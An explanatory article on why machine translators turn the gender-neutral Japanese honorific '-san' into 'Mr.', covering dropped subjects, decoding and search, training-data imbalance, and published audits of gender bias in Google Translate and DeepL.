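# Why machine translation turns Japanese "san" into "Mr.", and what corrects it

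## What "san" means and why English asks for more

Japanese speakers add the polite suffix *-san* (さん), an honorific, to the name of almost anyone they are not close to. It doesn't indicate whether the person is a man or a woman. English has no everyday gender-neutral equivalent, since "Mr." is for men, and "Mrs.", "Miss" and "Ms." are for women. This mismatch arises whenever software translates a name with the suffix, and the result is often "Mr.". *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), a paper on designing voice assistants for Japanese users, reports this problem in two widely used public translators, Google Translate and DeepL. Similar problems arise wherever one language leaves gender open and the other does not. Finnish and Turkish, for instance, have a single pronoun for "he" and "she".

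### The suffix and its relatives

The Japan news site SoraNews24 describes -san as a sign of polite respect and adds that a name with no suffix can sound brusque. The suffix follows given names as readily as family names. It also doesn't indicate marital status. The language blog AlexRockinJapanese points out in *What Does San Mean in Japanese?* that Ito-san could be Mr., Mrs., Miss or Ms. Ito.

Much of the time, -san follows something other than a personal name. *話し言葉における敬語形式の出現実態* (2005), from Japan's national language institute (国立国語研究所), counted four honorific suffixes in about a million words of recorded conference papers and short speeches on everyday themes. -San accounted for 999 of the 1,166 cases, but only 200 of them came after a person's name. Family terms such as "mother" (294 cases) and trades (225, including 21 soba shops and 21 doctors) were each more common. Another 25 cases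 followed the names of organisations or words for them, including banks, IBM and Hitachi. All the recordings were monologues, so the count is a poor guide to how people address each other face to face.

In business, the company name often stands in for the person's name. Mogi, in *Japanese Ways of Addressing People* (2002), gives "Panasonic-san" and "NEC-san" as ordinary forms of address, along with *shachō-san* for a company president. "Mr. Panasonic" would be a wrong translation whoever was being addressed, because Panasonic is the company's name. Mogi also describes a course for 38 Japanese people working in 29 countries, who could not remember one another's names and used country names instead, such as "Iran-san" and "Kenya-kun".

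Other suffixes carry more information, or a different kind. *-Sama* is more deferential and is used for customers, gods and the addressee of a letter. *-Kun* is used mostly for boys and men, usually by someone of equal or higher standing, though Mogi notes that bosses also use it for women at work. *-Chan* is affectionate and is used for small children, girls and close friends. The wrong suffix can offend. In October 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered a man to pay 220,000 yen to a former colleague for sexual harassment. The judge called his use of *-chan* unnecessary in a workplace, although, as SoraNews24 stresses, he had also made remarks about her looks and figure.

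*Sensei*, literally "teacher", replaces -san for teachers, doctors, lawyers, politicians and writers, and it also doesn't indicate gender. According to Mogi, a national language committee urged people to use -san instead of the overused *sensei*, and the public protested that -san sounded less respectful. A patient would therefore normally call a doctor named Tanaka "Tanaka-sensei", so "Tanaka-san" suggests that the speaker has some other relation to Tanaka.

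The suffix -san is neutral in meaning, but people can still use it in gendered ways. In a survey at a Tokyo high school that Mogi cites, women teachers tended to call girls by family name and -san, and boys by family name and -kun. In *新聞はジェンダーをどのように表現してきたか*, a study of how newspapers express gender, 田中 examined a double standard in the press, which used -san and the more formal *-shi* differently for women and men. A reader can't work out the gender of a particular Tanaka-san from either habit. If anything, the school pattern would favour a woman, so it doesn't support reading -san as "Mr."

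English titles convey more information than -san and can be used in fewer contexts. "Mr." and "Ms." indicate gender, and "Mrs." and "Miss" also indicate marital status. "Mx." indicates neither. It appeared in print in 1977 and the Oxford English Dictionary added it in 2015, but it is still much rarer than the others, and a reader may take it to mean that the person is non-binary or has asked for it. "Dr." and "Professor" are also gender-neutral, but they imply a qualification. None of these titles goes with a given name as naturally as -san does.

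### Subjects that Japanese leaves out

A neutral title would solve only part of the problem, because an English text that mentions Tanaka will soon need a pronoun, and Japanese often has none. Japanese speakers leave out a subject that the listener can work out, and the verb does not change to show who is acting, so *kimasu* can mean "I come", "she comes" or "they come". Linguists call a missing pronoun a zero pronoun. Dropped subjects matter most here because English must supply them. *A Survey on Zero Pronoun Translation* (2023) separates zero pronouns that refer back to something already mentioned from those that do not. It also found that the rate of missing pronouns varies greatly with the kind of text. In Chinese, which also drops pronouns, 26% were missing from dialogue and 7% from newswire.

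*Zero-pronoun Data Augmentation for Japanese-to-English Translation* (2021) used software to match the words of Japanese sentences to those of their English translations, and counted an English pronoun as dropped if it had no Japanese match. In conversation, 80% or more of the instances of "I" and "you" were dropped, while rarer pronouns were dropped less often. These figures are rough because they include pronouns whose Japanese counterparts the software missed. A simple statistical classifier that guessed the missing pronouns recovered 78.2% of the "I"s, 3.1% of the "he"s and none of the "she"s.

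Japanese has words for "he" and "she", *kare* and *kanojo*, but they are much less useful than the English ones. Mogi explains that they often mean "boyfriend" and "girlfriend", and that speakers avoid them for anyone older or senior unless they want to show disapproval. Words for "you" are also risky. One Japanese company fired a foreign employee who had called the boss *anata*. A polite text about a doctor tends to repeat the name or omit it, and can go on for pages without revealing the doctor's gender.

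English grammar rarely allows a speaker to leave out the subject or object. *One Model to Learn Both* (2019) gives a Chinese example in which someone praises a cake, then asks a question with neither. The right translation is "Did you bake it?", but the software produced "Are you baked?". Earlier lines of a conversation sometimes help. In Japanese dialogues from *Towards Speech Dialogue Translation Mediating Speakers of Different Languages* (2023), the systems correctly supplied an unsaid "she" when they had the surrounding conversation. No system supplied the unsaid "they" in a line meaning "They all want to know when it will be restocked", where the Japanese also leaves out the verb for asking.

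### One example and its translations

Two short sentences contain both difficulties:

田中さんは医者です。明日来ます。
*Tanaka-san wa isha desu. Ashita kimasu.*

Word for word, this is roughly "As for Tanaka-san, doctor is. Tomorrow come." *Isha* means a doctor of any gender. The second sentence has no subject, so the reader assumes it is still about Tanaka. Since people do not add -san to their own names, the speaker must be someone other than Tanaka. A translator could justify any of the following versions, depending on what else is known about Tanaka.

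| First sentence | Second sentence | What the version adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Tanaka is a doctor. | He is coming tomorrow. | Tanaka is a man | The openness about gender; the politeness survives |
| Ms. Tanaka is a doctor. | She is coming tomorrow. | Tanaka is a woman | The openness about gender; the politeness survives |
| Dr. Tanaka is a doctor. | They are coming tomorrow, or Dr. Tanaka is coming tomorrow. | A professional title that the speaker did not use | The news in the first sentence, which now repeats itself |
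| Tanaka-san is a doctor. | They are coming tomorrow, or Tanaka-san is coming tomorrow. | A visibly Japanese setting | The politeness, for readers who do not know the suffix |
| Tanaka is a doctor. | They are coming tomorrow, or Tanaka is coming tomorrow. | A blunt or journalistic tone | The politeness, for every reader |

"Mrs." and "Miss" are also possible, but they specify marital status as well as gender. Using the bare name loses information. In Japanese, staff at Tanaka's own clinic would drop the suffix when talking to a visitor, because speakers do not use honorifics for members of their own group in front of outsiders. Someone who says "Tanaka-san" is therefore probably not talking to an outsider about a member of their own group, and plain "Tanaka" removes that clue.

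A neutral title also helps little if the next sentence begins with "he". "They" avoids that, but in this example it could suggest that several people are coming, and repeating the name sounds stiff. A translator who sees both sentences can merge them: "Tanaka-san, who is a doctor, is coming tomorrow." If the translator knows nothing more about Tanaka, this is probably the most faithful choice, provided the reader knows what -san means.

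### When "Mr." is an error

On their own, the two sentences are gender-ambiguous, meaning that neither the text nor its context shows whether Tanaka is a man or a woman. If an earlier sentence calls Tanaka-san a mother of two, they become gender-resolvable, because the context now shows that Tanaka is a woman. "Mr. Tanaka" is a guess in the ambiguous case and may be correct, but in the resolvable case it contradicts the source. If Tanaka is a woman, both translations misgender her, or refer to her by a gender that is not hers, but more careful reading could have prevented only the second error. Given names make the distinction somewhat less clear, since Hanako is a woman's name and nearly settles the question, while Kaoru can be a man's or a woman's.

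Wrong guesses can also follow different patterns. A masculine default uses a masculine form when the source is gender-ambiguous, whatever the sentence is about. A stereotyped choice follows an association, such as "he" for an engineer or "she" for a nurse. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) takes the idea of "male defaults" from a 2014 article by Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, and sets out to measure gender bias by having Google Translate translate sentences from gender-neutral languages into English. The example of Tanaka the doctor does not distinguish the two patterns well, since many people associate doctors with men and both patterns lead to "he". Replacing *isha* with *kangoshi*, "nurse", separates them, because a masculine default still gives "he" while a stereotyped choice gives "she".

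Translation into Japanese has the opposite problem. "Dr. Tanaka is coming tomorrow" does not show who is talking to whom, yet the form of the Japanese verb depends on it. Friends would say *kuru*, and strangers would say *kimasu*. A speaker who wants to honour Tanaka would say *irasshaimasu*, and Tanaka's own staff, speaking humbly to a patient, would say *mairimasu*. Such verb forms and vocabulary make up honorific speech, or *keigo*, and an English source seldom contains enough information to choose among them.

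Two kinds of software now make these choices. A dedicated translation model is a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) trained only to translate, usually on paired sentences in two languages. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of general text model behind chat assistants, and it translates when a user tells it to.

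## How a model arrives at "Mr.": probabilities and training text

Neither kind of software looks -san up in a dictionary. Both write the English one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and before each token they calculate a probability for everything in their vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole translation:

p(y|x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

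Here x is the Japanese source and y is a possible English translation. The token at position t is y_t, and y_<t means all the tokens before it. The bar means "given", and ∏ means multiplying over every position from first to last. Each new token therefore depends on the Japanese text and the English already written. For an LLM, x also includes the user's instruction to translate.

A dedicated translation model learns its probabilities from a large number of human translations. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the translators' tokens more probable. The usual penalty for a poor fit is cross-entropy, −∑ q_i log p_i, where q_i is the share of translators who chose option i and p_i is the model's probability for that option. The penalty is smallest when p_i equals q_i for every option. So if translators wrote "Mr." in 70% of the training sentences that resemble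 a new one, an ideally trained model would give "Mr." a probability of 0.70. An LLM learns in much the same way, but mostly from ordinary, untranslated text.

### From a probability to a title

The software still has to turn its probabilities into a single translation. Suppose the text does not settle Tanaka-san's gender, and the model gives "Mr." a probability of 0.70, "Ms." 0.20 and "-san" 0.10 (invented numbers). Strictly, the third option at this position is the token "Tanaka", since the suffix comes after the name. If the software picks the most likely option, it writes "Mr." every time it translates the sentence, so a 70% share of the training text becomes 100% of the output.

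Now suppose that a company translates documents about 1,000 such people, 400 of them women and 600 of them men. The software calls everyone "Mr." and misgenders 400 people. Another method, sampling, picks an option at random in proportion to the probabilities. It would produce different errors:

| Rule | Women called "Mr." | Men called "Ms." | People misgendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the likeliest option | 400 | 0 | 400 |
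| Sample from the probabilities (average result) | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Always write "-san" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two totals are equal only because of the particular numbers used here. Sampling would spread the errors over both groups, but it could also translate the same person's title as "Mr." on one page and "Ms." on the next, which clients would not accept.

Always choosing the most likely option also hides how close the probabilities were. With "Mr." at 0.45 and "Ms." at 0.40, the company would still get 1,000 people called "Mr." More balanced training text would therefore change this choice only if it made a different option the most likely.

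### How "Mr." leads to "he"

The Japanese sentence 田中さんは明日来ると言いました (*Tanaka-san wa ashita kuru to iimashita*) means that Tanaka-san said that someone, presumably Tanaka, would come tomorrow. English needs a pronoun before "would". By then the model has already written a title, which is part of y_<t.

In another invented example, the model gives "he" a probability of 0.90 and "she" 0.01 after "Mr. Tanaka said that". If "Mr." has a probability of 0.70, then, ignoring the words in between, "Mr." followed by "he" has a probability of 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and "Mr." followed by "she" has 0.007. After "Tanaka-san said that", the model might give "he" 0.60 and "she" 0.25. The neutral suffix makes "she" more likely, but still less likely than "he". The Japanese is the same in both cases, so the model has no new information about Tanaka.

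A study of French gives some idea of how strong this pull can be, although it did not involve translation. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) tested six LLMs for bias toward masculine generics, which are masculine nouns used for mixed groups or people of unknown gender. About 28% of answers showed the bias when the instructions contained no masculine generics, compared with about 79% when they did. Some of that increase may come from answers repeating nouns from the instructions.

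Whether "Mr." can influence a pronoun in the next sentence depends on how much text the software handles at once. Saunders and Olsen (2023) noted in *Gender, names and other mysteries* that most translation systems at the time handled each sentence in isolation. Such a system would receive *Ashita kimasu* ("tomorrow come") without Tanaka, the title or the doctor, and might translate it as "I'm coming tomorrow". It would also miss an earlier sentence that called Tanaka a mother of two. A passage from which a human reader can work out someone's gender can therefore reach the software as a series of gender-ambiguous sentences.

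A German example shows what can follow. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, had a model translate an English news sentence about a politician named Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". German has to mark the gender of "who". Earlier sentences in the article showed that Calderon should be feminine, but the model did not have them. Its top translation used the masculine *der*, with a log probability of −12.3, and the otherwise identical version with the feminine *die* came second at −14.6. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model rated the masculine version about ten times as likely. (What models do with context that they can see is a separate question, which controlled tests address.)

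### Does the search make the imbalance worse?

Calculating the probability of every possible translation would take far too long, so the software searches for a likely one. The simplest search, greedy decoding, picks the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial translations at once. With a beam width of 2, it would start with "Mr." and "Ms.", extend both, keep the two best results, and repeat until the sentences end. This produces a ranked list of finished translations, called an n-best list, and the software normally outputs the first.

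In the example above, "Tanaka-san" would drop out of that search after the first token. A wider beam would keep it, but "Tanaka-san" would start with a seventh of the probability of "Mr.". For the "Tanaka-san" translation to end up more probable, the rest of the sentence would have to be more than seven times as probable after "Tanaka-san" as after "Mr. Tanaka", and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

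In the best-known experiment on whether search amplifies an imbalance, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, 2020) translated German news into English with beam search and with sampling. Where the human translation had "she", the output also had it 35% of the time with sampling and 4% with beam search. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did, and never made the opposite mistake.

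Those differences are probably too large, because the two models were not trained for the same length of time. Beam search normally scores much higher on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations. To make the scores equal, Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam-search model after a third of a pass through the data. A model trained so briefly may overuse common words with any search method.

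Their comparison of fully trained models is better evidence. In translation from German or French into English, moving from sampling towards the most likely output increased the masculine share of the pronouns. In translation from English into German, it increased the share of *sie*, which they counted as feminine. But *sie* can mean "she", "they" or "you", so it is more common than *er*, "he". In both cases the search favoured the more frequent word, which in English text is usually "he".

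How thoroughly the software searches seems to matter much less. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) compared greedy decoding with a beam width of 5 on sentences that pair a job with the less expected gender, such as a sister who is a physician. For Spanish, accuracy was 44.9% with greedy decoding and 44.2% with the beam; for German, it was 39.2% and 39.7%. When Saunders and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 20, accuracy on a similar challenge set fell by about one percentage point in German, Spanish and Hebrew. Greedy decoding and beam search both look for the most likely output, so these findings are consistent with the results on sampling.

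Saunders and colleagues also found that the correct form was often among the lower-ranked candidates. When they used the person's known gender to choose from the 20 German candidates, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.3%. In the sentences this corrected, the model had assigned the correct form a reasonable probability, but taking only the top candidate discarded it.

In other cases, the model gives the feminine form almost no probability. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, had dedicated translation models translate an English sentence about a mechanic referred to only as "they". They sampled 128 translations each into Spanish, French, Russian and Ukrainian, and the mechanic was masculine in all of them. The sampling method discards very improbable tokens, so the feminine form may have had a tiny probability, but replacing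 beam search with sampling would not have changed the mechanic's gender.

The same study measured uncertainty more generally with entropy, the average of −log p over the possible outputs. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. For the invented probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, it is about 0.80, against a maximum of 1.10 for three options. Entropy should be higher when the source leaves gender open. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a version that also accounts for similarity of meaning, and found the reverse in two of the four languages. In one family of models, entropy was lower for gender-ambiguous sentences than for the others in Spanish (1.12 against 1.23) and French (1.43 against 1.79). It was higher in Ukrainian and Russian, as expected, even though the models for those two languages translated less well overall.

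LLMs have not removed the problem. *ConGA* (2026), which sets out guidelines for labelling gender in translations, also tested two LLM-based systems on English text with no clue to a person's gender. Both produced mostly masculine forms and rarely feminine ones. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) introduced Prior Bias, a measure of a model's assumption about gender when the text has no cue. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches an LLM to follow requests, reduced this bias.

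Search therefore explains only part of the masculine default. It turns a majority into near-unanimity, but something else has to produce the majority.

### Society, design and use

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a 2021 survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, is the usual account of where that majority comes from. It uses three categories from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum on bias in computer systems, and treats them as points on a continuum.

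Pre-existing bias comes from society and reaches the model through its training text. Women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament debates, because fewer women held seats. Bias in habits of wording is harder to see. One linguist searched a text collection and found 155 cases in which the writer specified that a doctor was female (for example, "lady doctor") and only 14 in which the writer specified that a doctor was male. In such training text, plain "doctor" refers mainly to men, and adding more sentences about women would not necessarily change that.

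Technical bias comes from decisions about data, model design, training and testing, including the decision to deliver only the most likely translation. Savoldi and colleagues say Roberts and colleagues proved that beam search skews towards masculine pronouns, but that is too strong given the unequal training and the result for *sie*. Methods that make a model faster can also worsen bias. Renduchintala and colleagues combined several of them and cut German translation time by 80%, while BLEU fell from 27.2 to 24.7. Accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs fell from 31.6% to 14.8%, even though every test sentence stated the person's gender. A developer who checked only BLEU would have missed most of the harm. If the test text has the same imbalance as the training text, ordinary scoring can even reward a masculine default.

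Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting its developers did not plan for, or when expectations change. A model trained mostly on parliamentary debates or business letters might, with some justification, give "Mr." a high probability. If a hospital then uses it to translate a staff list on which most nurses are women, the same probability produces far more errors. Changing expectations affected Google Translate, which for years gave a single translation for a word like "professor" and in 2018 began to show both a feminine and a masculine one for some queries.

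### What a Japanese-English collection contains

Direct evidence on Japanese training text is scarce. The most relevant count covers pronouns. *"I'm" Lost in Translation* (Seaborn and Kim, 2023) examines the December 2022 English and Japanese versions of Tatoeba, a public collection of sentences that volunteers translate. Software picked out the pronouns and sorted them into masculine, feminine and ambiguous (such as "I", "you" and "they").

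| Language | Masculine pronouns | Feminine pronouns | Ambiguous pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43,453 | 19,025 | 148,903 |
| Japanese | 50,350 | 17,123 | 61,916 |

Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by 2.3 to 1 in English and by 2.9 to 1 in Japanese. Among pairs in which the English had only ambiguous pronouns, the Japanese had only masculine pronouns in 11,220 and only feminine pronouns in 96, a ratio of 117 to 1.

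That ratio depends a good deal on how Seaborn and Kim sorted the words, with 21 on their masculine list and three on their feminine list. The masculine list includes *kimi*, an informal "you" that can address anyone. Sim (2013), in *A Morphological Analyzer for Japanese Nouns, Verbs and Adjectives*, gives *kimi* no gender, although he marks *omae*, a rougher "you", as male. An English "you" paired with *kimi* therefore counts as a switch from ambiguous to masculine even though no gender has been added. The list also includes *boku* and *ore*, which mean "I" and do suggest a male speaker. Many women call themselves *watashi*, which is on the ambiguous list, so the method detects male speakers much more readily than female ones.

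Seaborn and Kim count *karera* ("they") as masculine in one common spelling (彼ら) and as ambiguous in another (彼等). There is a case for counting 彼ら as masculine, since its first character means "he". *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese test of social bias in language models, spells the word phonetically in a question about a lesbian couple because automatic translation had wrongly used 彼ら. The published totals do not show how many of the 11,220 pairs involve *kimi*, *boku* or *karera*, so it's impossible to correct the ratio.

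The paper is also inconsistent about its third hypothesis, which predicted a masculine bias in translation from English to Japanese. Seaborn and Kim first call it supported because masculine and ambiguous pronouns were often exchanged, then reject it because masculine pronouns tended to change or disappear. They report that 37% of masculine pronouns had no match in the other language, compared with 13% of feminine ones. Since volunteers translate in both directions, nobody knows which sentence in a pair is the original.

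Another part of the same table is more useful for explaining "he". In 4,504 pairs, the English had only masculine pronouns and the Japanese had none, compared with 1,242 pairs for feminine pronouns. The ratio is 3.6 to 1, while in the pairs where both languages had pronouns of the same gender it is 2.2 to 1. The masculine majority in Tatoeba is therefore larger in the sentences where a model trained on it would have to supply the pronoun itself. Some of these Japanese sentences may indicate the gender in another way, with a word such as "mother" or a well-known name, so not all of the 4,504 require a guess. But the comparison does not depend on the disputed lists of Japanese masculine words the way the 117-to-1 ratio does.

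### What a model learns from names

Names also affect the probabilities. A model learns which English words tend to appear near a name, and those words may refer to somebody else. It has no list that marks Hanako as a woman's name.

Saunders and Olsen measured how often this could happen in film subtitles and European Parliament debates, using English paired with German, French and Spanish. They looked for sentences with a probable name in both languages and gendered wording near it in the translation. Between 82% and 94% of these had no "he", "she" or related pronoun in the English. Most of these training pairs therefore contained a name and a gendered translation but lacked the most obvious evidence for the gender. The figures for the debates are rough because the method often misclassified countries and organisations as people.

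The gendered words often did not refer to the named person. Human judges checked samples of the sentences without pronouns and thought the wording could refer to that person in fewer than a third of them. In the subtitle "You're asking me to kill my son, Ruth," for example, Ruth could be the listener or, less plausibly, the son. In the French subtitles, "John" appeared near masculine wording 2.2 times as often as near feminine wording, a weaker association than most English speakers would expect.

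Researchers disagree about what a model should do with such associations. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* that a system must work out the gender of a name to translate correctly. They found that leading systems did this badly, especially for women's given names. Saunders and Olsen argue that systems shouldn't try to infer gender from names, because Andrea is a man's name in some countries and a woman's in others, many surnames double as given names, and some people choose a name because it doesn't suggest a gender. They would rather have the system offer several versions or let the user specify the gender.

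A system that ignored given names would more often make bad mistakes like translating "Hanako-san" as "Mr. Hanako". But most people in a Japanese business document appear under their family names, so a better reading of given names would not help translate their titles. Saunders and Olsen's method would also need changes to work on Japanese, because it relies on names being spelled the same way in both languages.

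### Counts and glosses of -san

None of these studies counts titles. There appears to be no published count of how often translators in Japanese-English collections render -san as "Mr.", "Ms." or "-san", though one may exist. The 0.70 in the example could therefore be much too high or too low for any real model. Making such a count would not be especially difficult, since software that matches words across languages could find each name with -san and record what stands next to the name in English. The count would need to separate family names from given names. It would also need to separate kinds of text, because translators are likely to treat the suffix very differently in a business letter and in a fan translation of a comic.

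Such a count would also have to allow for cases in which "Mr." is correct. If most of the people in a collection of business news are men, and the translators knew who they were, a high share of "Mr." would reflect who was in the news rather than the translators' guesses. The model would learn the same probability either way.

People who write about Japanese sometimes use "Mr." too. Sim, whose paper describes software for analysing Japanese words, glosses 田中さん as "Mr. Tanaka" and the next example, 田中君 (with the suffix -kun), as "Tanaka" with the note "informal". Sim thus gives a masculine title to the gender-neutral suffix but not to -kun, which people use mainly for boys and men. The software attaches no gender to -san. It also doesn't label the suffix as formal, on the grounds that -san is the standard polite form.

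This is one gloss in a student project, so it doesn't show how common the habit is among linguists, and it isn't evidence about dictionaries. AlexRockinJapanese gives four English titles for Ito-san, so some other writers are more careful. Still, a short gloss has room for only one translation, and its author is tempted to use the most familiar title, which is also what the software tends to produce.

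### Is the likeliest form the best guess?

"Mr." is a defensible choice if the software must choose a gendered title and has no information about the person, because choosing the more common gender produces the fewest mistakes. In the example of 1,000 people, calling everyone "Mr." would misgender 400, and calling everyone "Ms." would misgender 600. Choosing at random, with "Mr." for 60% and "Ms." for 40%, would misgender 480 on average. No rule that ignores individual differences and always gives a gendered title does better than calling everyone "Mr."

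Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, turned this reasoning into a measure. They compare a translator with an "optimal" one that always uses the pronoun of the majority in an occupation, rather than with an even split between "he" and "she", because most occupations are not evenly split. If 60% of the workers are women, the optimal translator writes "she" and receives 40 error points for the men it leaves out, while a translator that writes "he" receives 60. The bias score is B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o, where E_t is the error of the translator under test and E_o is the optimal error. The translator that writes "he" therefore scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5.

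Google Translate failed even this lenient standard. In April 2020, Farkas and Németh used it to translate Hungarian sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun and compared the results with the Hungarian census. It used "he" for 67% of occupations with a female majority, but "she" for only 14% of those with a male majority. A system that guessed only from the share of men and women in each occupation would not have made so many more mistakes in one direction.

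The defence also depends on the model's odds matching the people in the user's documents, but those odds reflect its training text. If 600 of the 1,000 people were women, the same software would still write "Mr." and misgender all 600. Even a low total of errors can be unfairly distributed. In the original example, the rule misgenders all 400 women and none of the men.

The more basic objection is that a translator often doesn't have to choose between "Mr." and "Ms." Farkas and Németh's optimal translator can choose only "he" or "she", so some error is unavoidable. English also allows "Tanaka-san", which doesn't require guessing Tanaka's gender. Staliūnaitė and colleagues make the related argument that a well-designed model should ask for clarification or offer several translations when the input is ambiguous.

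The software in the example does not choose "Tanaka-san" because that option has a probability of only 0.10, which reflects how often translators wrote it in similar sentences. Training does not account for how serious each possible mistake would be, because cross-entropy rewards only agreement with the training text. A neutral form does have drawbacks, as the reader may not recognise the suffix and the next sentence may still need a pronoun. A human translator writing for readers unfamiliar with the suffix might well prefer an English title, but could usually ask someone which one to use.

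## Audits of public translators on text that gives no gender

Auditors of a public translator, like its other users, see its output but not the probabilities behind it. They write sentences that leave gender open, submit them to the system, and count how many translations are masculine, feminine or neutral. Researchers have audited public translators with thousands of sentences since 2018, but almost all of those sentences are about occupations and pronouns, and there is much less evidence on -san and "Mr."

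### The remark about "Mr."

*Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity*, by Katie Seaborn, Yuto Sawa and Mizuki Watanabe, reports that Google Translate and DeepL turn -san into "Mr." The researchers asked 135 people, 64 American and 71 Japanese, to invent conversations with an ideal voice assistant about the weather, the news, and trouble with a friend or colleague. They were not auditing translators, and they mention "Mr." in one sentence of the discussion, as an example of translation software assuming a man. The paper gives no Japanese sentence that produced "Mr.", no count of how often it happened, and no date.

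The team had first-hand experience of DeepL. Two native speakers, one of Japanese and one of English, used it to translate the participants' answers and then translate them back, so they must have read a good deal of its output. The description of their method does not mention Google Translate, so it's unclear what the claim about Google Translate is based on. In a passage on gendered language, Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe contrast -san with the rare English title "M." and refer to an example translated from Japanese, in which the person is "the chairperson" and has neither a name nor a title.

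The remark is believable, and anyone can check a single case by typing 田中さん into either translator. But the remark doesn't show how often "Mr." appears, whether Hanako-san also becomes "Mr.", or whether a longer document gives a different result from a single line. The larger audits don't answer these questions either, because none of them used a name with -san.

The best-documented recent examples from Japanese concern pronouns. *The gender of Japanese doctors*, a May 2024 blog post by someone learning Japanese, reproduces screenshots of Google Translate translating Japanese sentences that had no pronoun.

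| Person described in Japanese | Pronoun in Google's English |
|---|---|
| A famous doctor | "he" |
| A famous nurse | "she" |
| A famous teacher | "he" |
| A sympathetic teacher | "he" and "she", as alternatives |
| Someone always kind, after a mention of "this nurse" | "she" |
| Someone always kind, after a mention of "this teacher" | "he" and "she", as alternatives |

"She" for the nurse is a stereotyped choice. The last two rows are more surprising because Google Translate evidently used the previous sentence to choose the pronoun, which most systems could not do a few years earlier. That sentence did not indicate anyone's gender, so it only introduced a stereotype about nurses.

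The blogger suggests that teachers got both pronouns because about half of Japan's teachers are women, so the training text may be more balanced. That would not explain why the famous teacher got only "he". The blogger also tried ChatGPT, which wrote "they", and warns that a learner's sentences may sound unnatural. A few hand-picked screenshots show that these outputs occurred, but not how often they occur.

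### Lists of occupations

Audits usually measure how often a translator produces each pronoun by putting a long list of occupations into one fixed sentence, or template. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, by Marcelo Prates, Pedro Avelar and Luis Lamb, did this for 12 languages in 2018, with 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Japanese template was あの人は…です (*ano hito wa … desu*), "that person is a …". The table gives the results for Japanese and six of the other languages. The rows do not add up to 100% because some translations contained no pronoun that the method could classify.

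| Source language | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.0% | 66.9% | 24.4% |
| Chinese | 6.0% | 51.7% | 24.3% |
| Turkish | 2.7% | 62.8% | 18.7% |
| Malay | 3.8% | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Finnish | 34.4% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| Hungarian | 34.3% | 58.3% | 0.0% |
| Basque | 0.4% | 5.5% | 58.6% |

In Japanese, Google Translate chose a masculine pronoun for 682 occupations, a neutral one for 249 and a feminine one for none. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives the Japanese feminine share as 0.196%, which would be two occupations, but zero fits better with the paper's average for all 12 languages. Either way, when Google Translate chose a gendered pronoun, it was almost always masculine. Finnish and Hungarian showed more stereotyping, with healthcare jobs translated as feminine significantly more often than masculine.

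These figures are eight years old, and Google changed its system within months of the test. They also come from an unusual kind of Japanese sentence. Prates and colleagues left out Korean partly because Korean speakers normally omit the pronoun, and a one-line template gives no context from which to recover it. Japanese speakers normally omit it too, but the Japanese template supplies a subject, "that person", so the audit did not test sentences with dropped subjects.

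Across the 12 languages, 11.8% of the translations were feminine, while women made up 35.9% of the workers in an average occupation on the list. Prates and colleagues concluded that the share of women in the American workforce could not explain the low share of feminine translations. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a translator that always chose the more likely pronoun would never write "she" if women held 36% of the jobs in every occupation.

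Farkas and Németh made this objection and designed their "optimal" translator to address it. They tested Google Translate on 742 Hungarian occupations in April 2020, and it wrote "he" for 79% of them. For 35% of the occupations, it chose the pronoun of the gender that was in the minority according to the Hungarian census. In 77% of those errors, it wrote "he" for a job done mostly by women. For example, it wrote "he" for "statistician", although 73% of Hungarian statisticians were women. Construction had the highest average bias of any sector, but there the bias was against men.

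They also asked a representative sample of 1,000 Hungarians how masculine or feminine 100 jobs seemed, collecting 200 ratings per job. Google's pronoun disagreed with public opinion for 20 jobs and with the census for 30, so it matched people's ideas about the jobs better than it matched who holds them. One would expect this of a system that learns from text, since writers' ideas about jobs shape what they write. The 100 jobs were not a random sample, however. Public opinion doesn't account for the masculine excess either, because in 17 of the 20 disagreements Google wrote "he" for a job that Hungarians considered feminine.

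### Small changes in wording

Small changes to the template can affect the results. Farkas and Németh found that a capital letter at the start of the Hungarian text, or a missing article, could change the pronoun in the translation. When they added "good" before the occupation, the masculine share rose from 79% to 84%, and with "very bad" it rose to 91%. Almost every change was from "she" to "he". Any added word seemed to favour "he", whereas a simple theory of prejudice might predict that negative words would favour "she".

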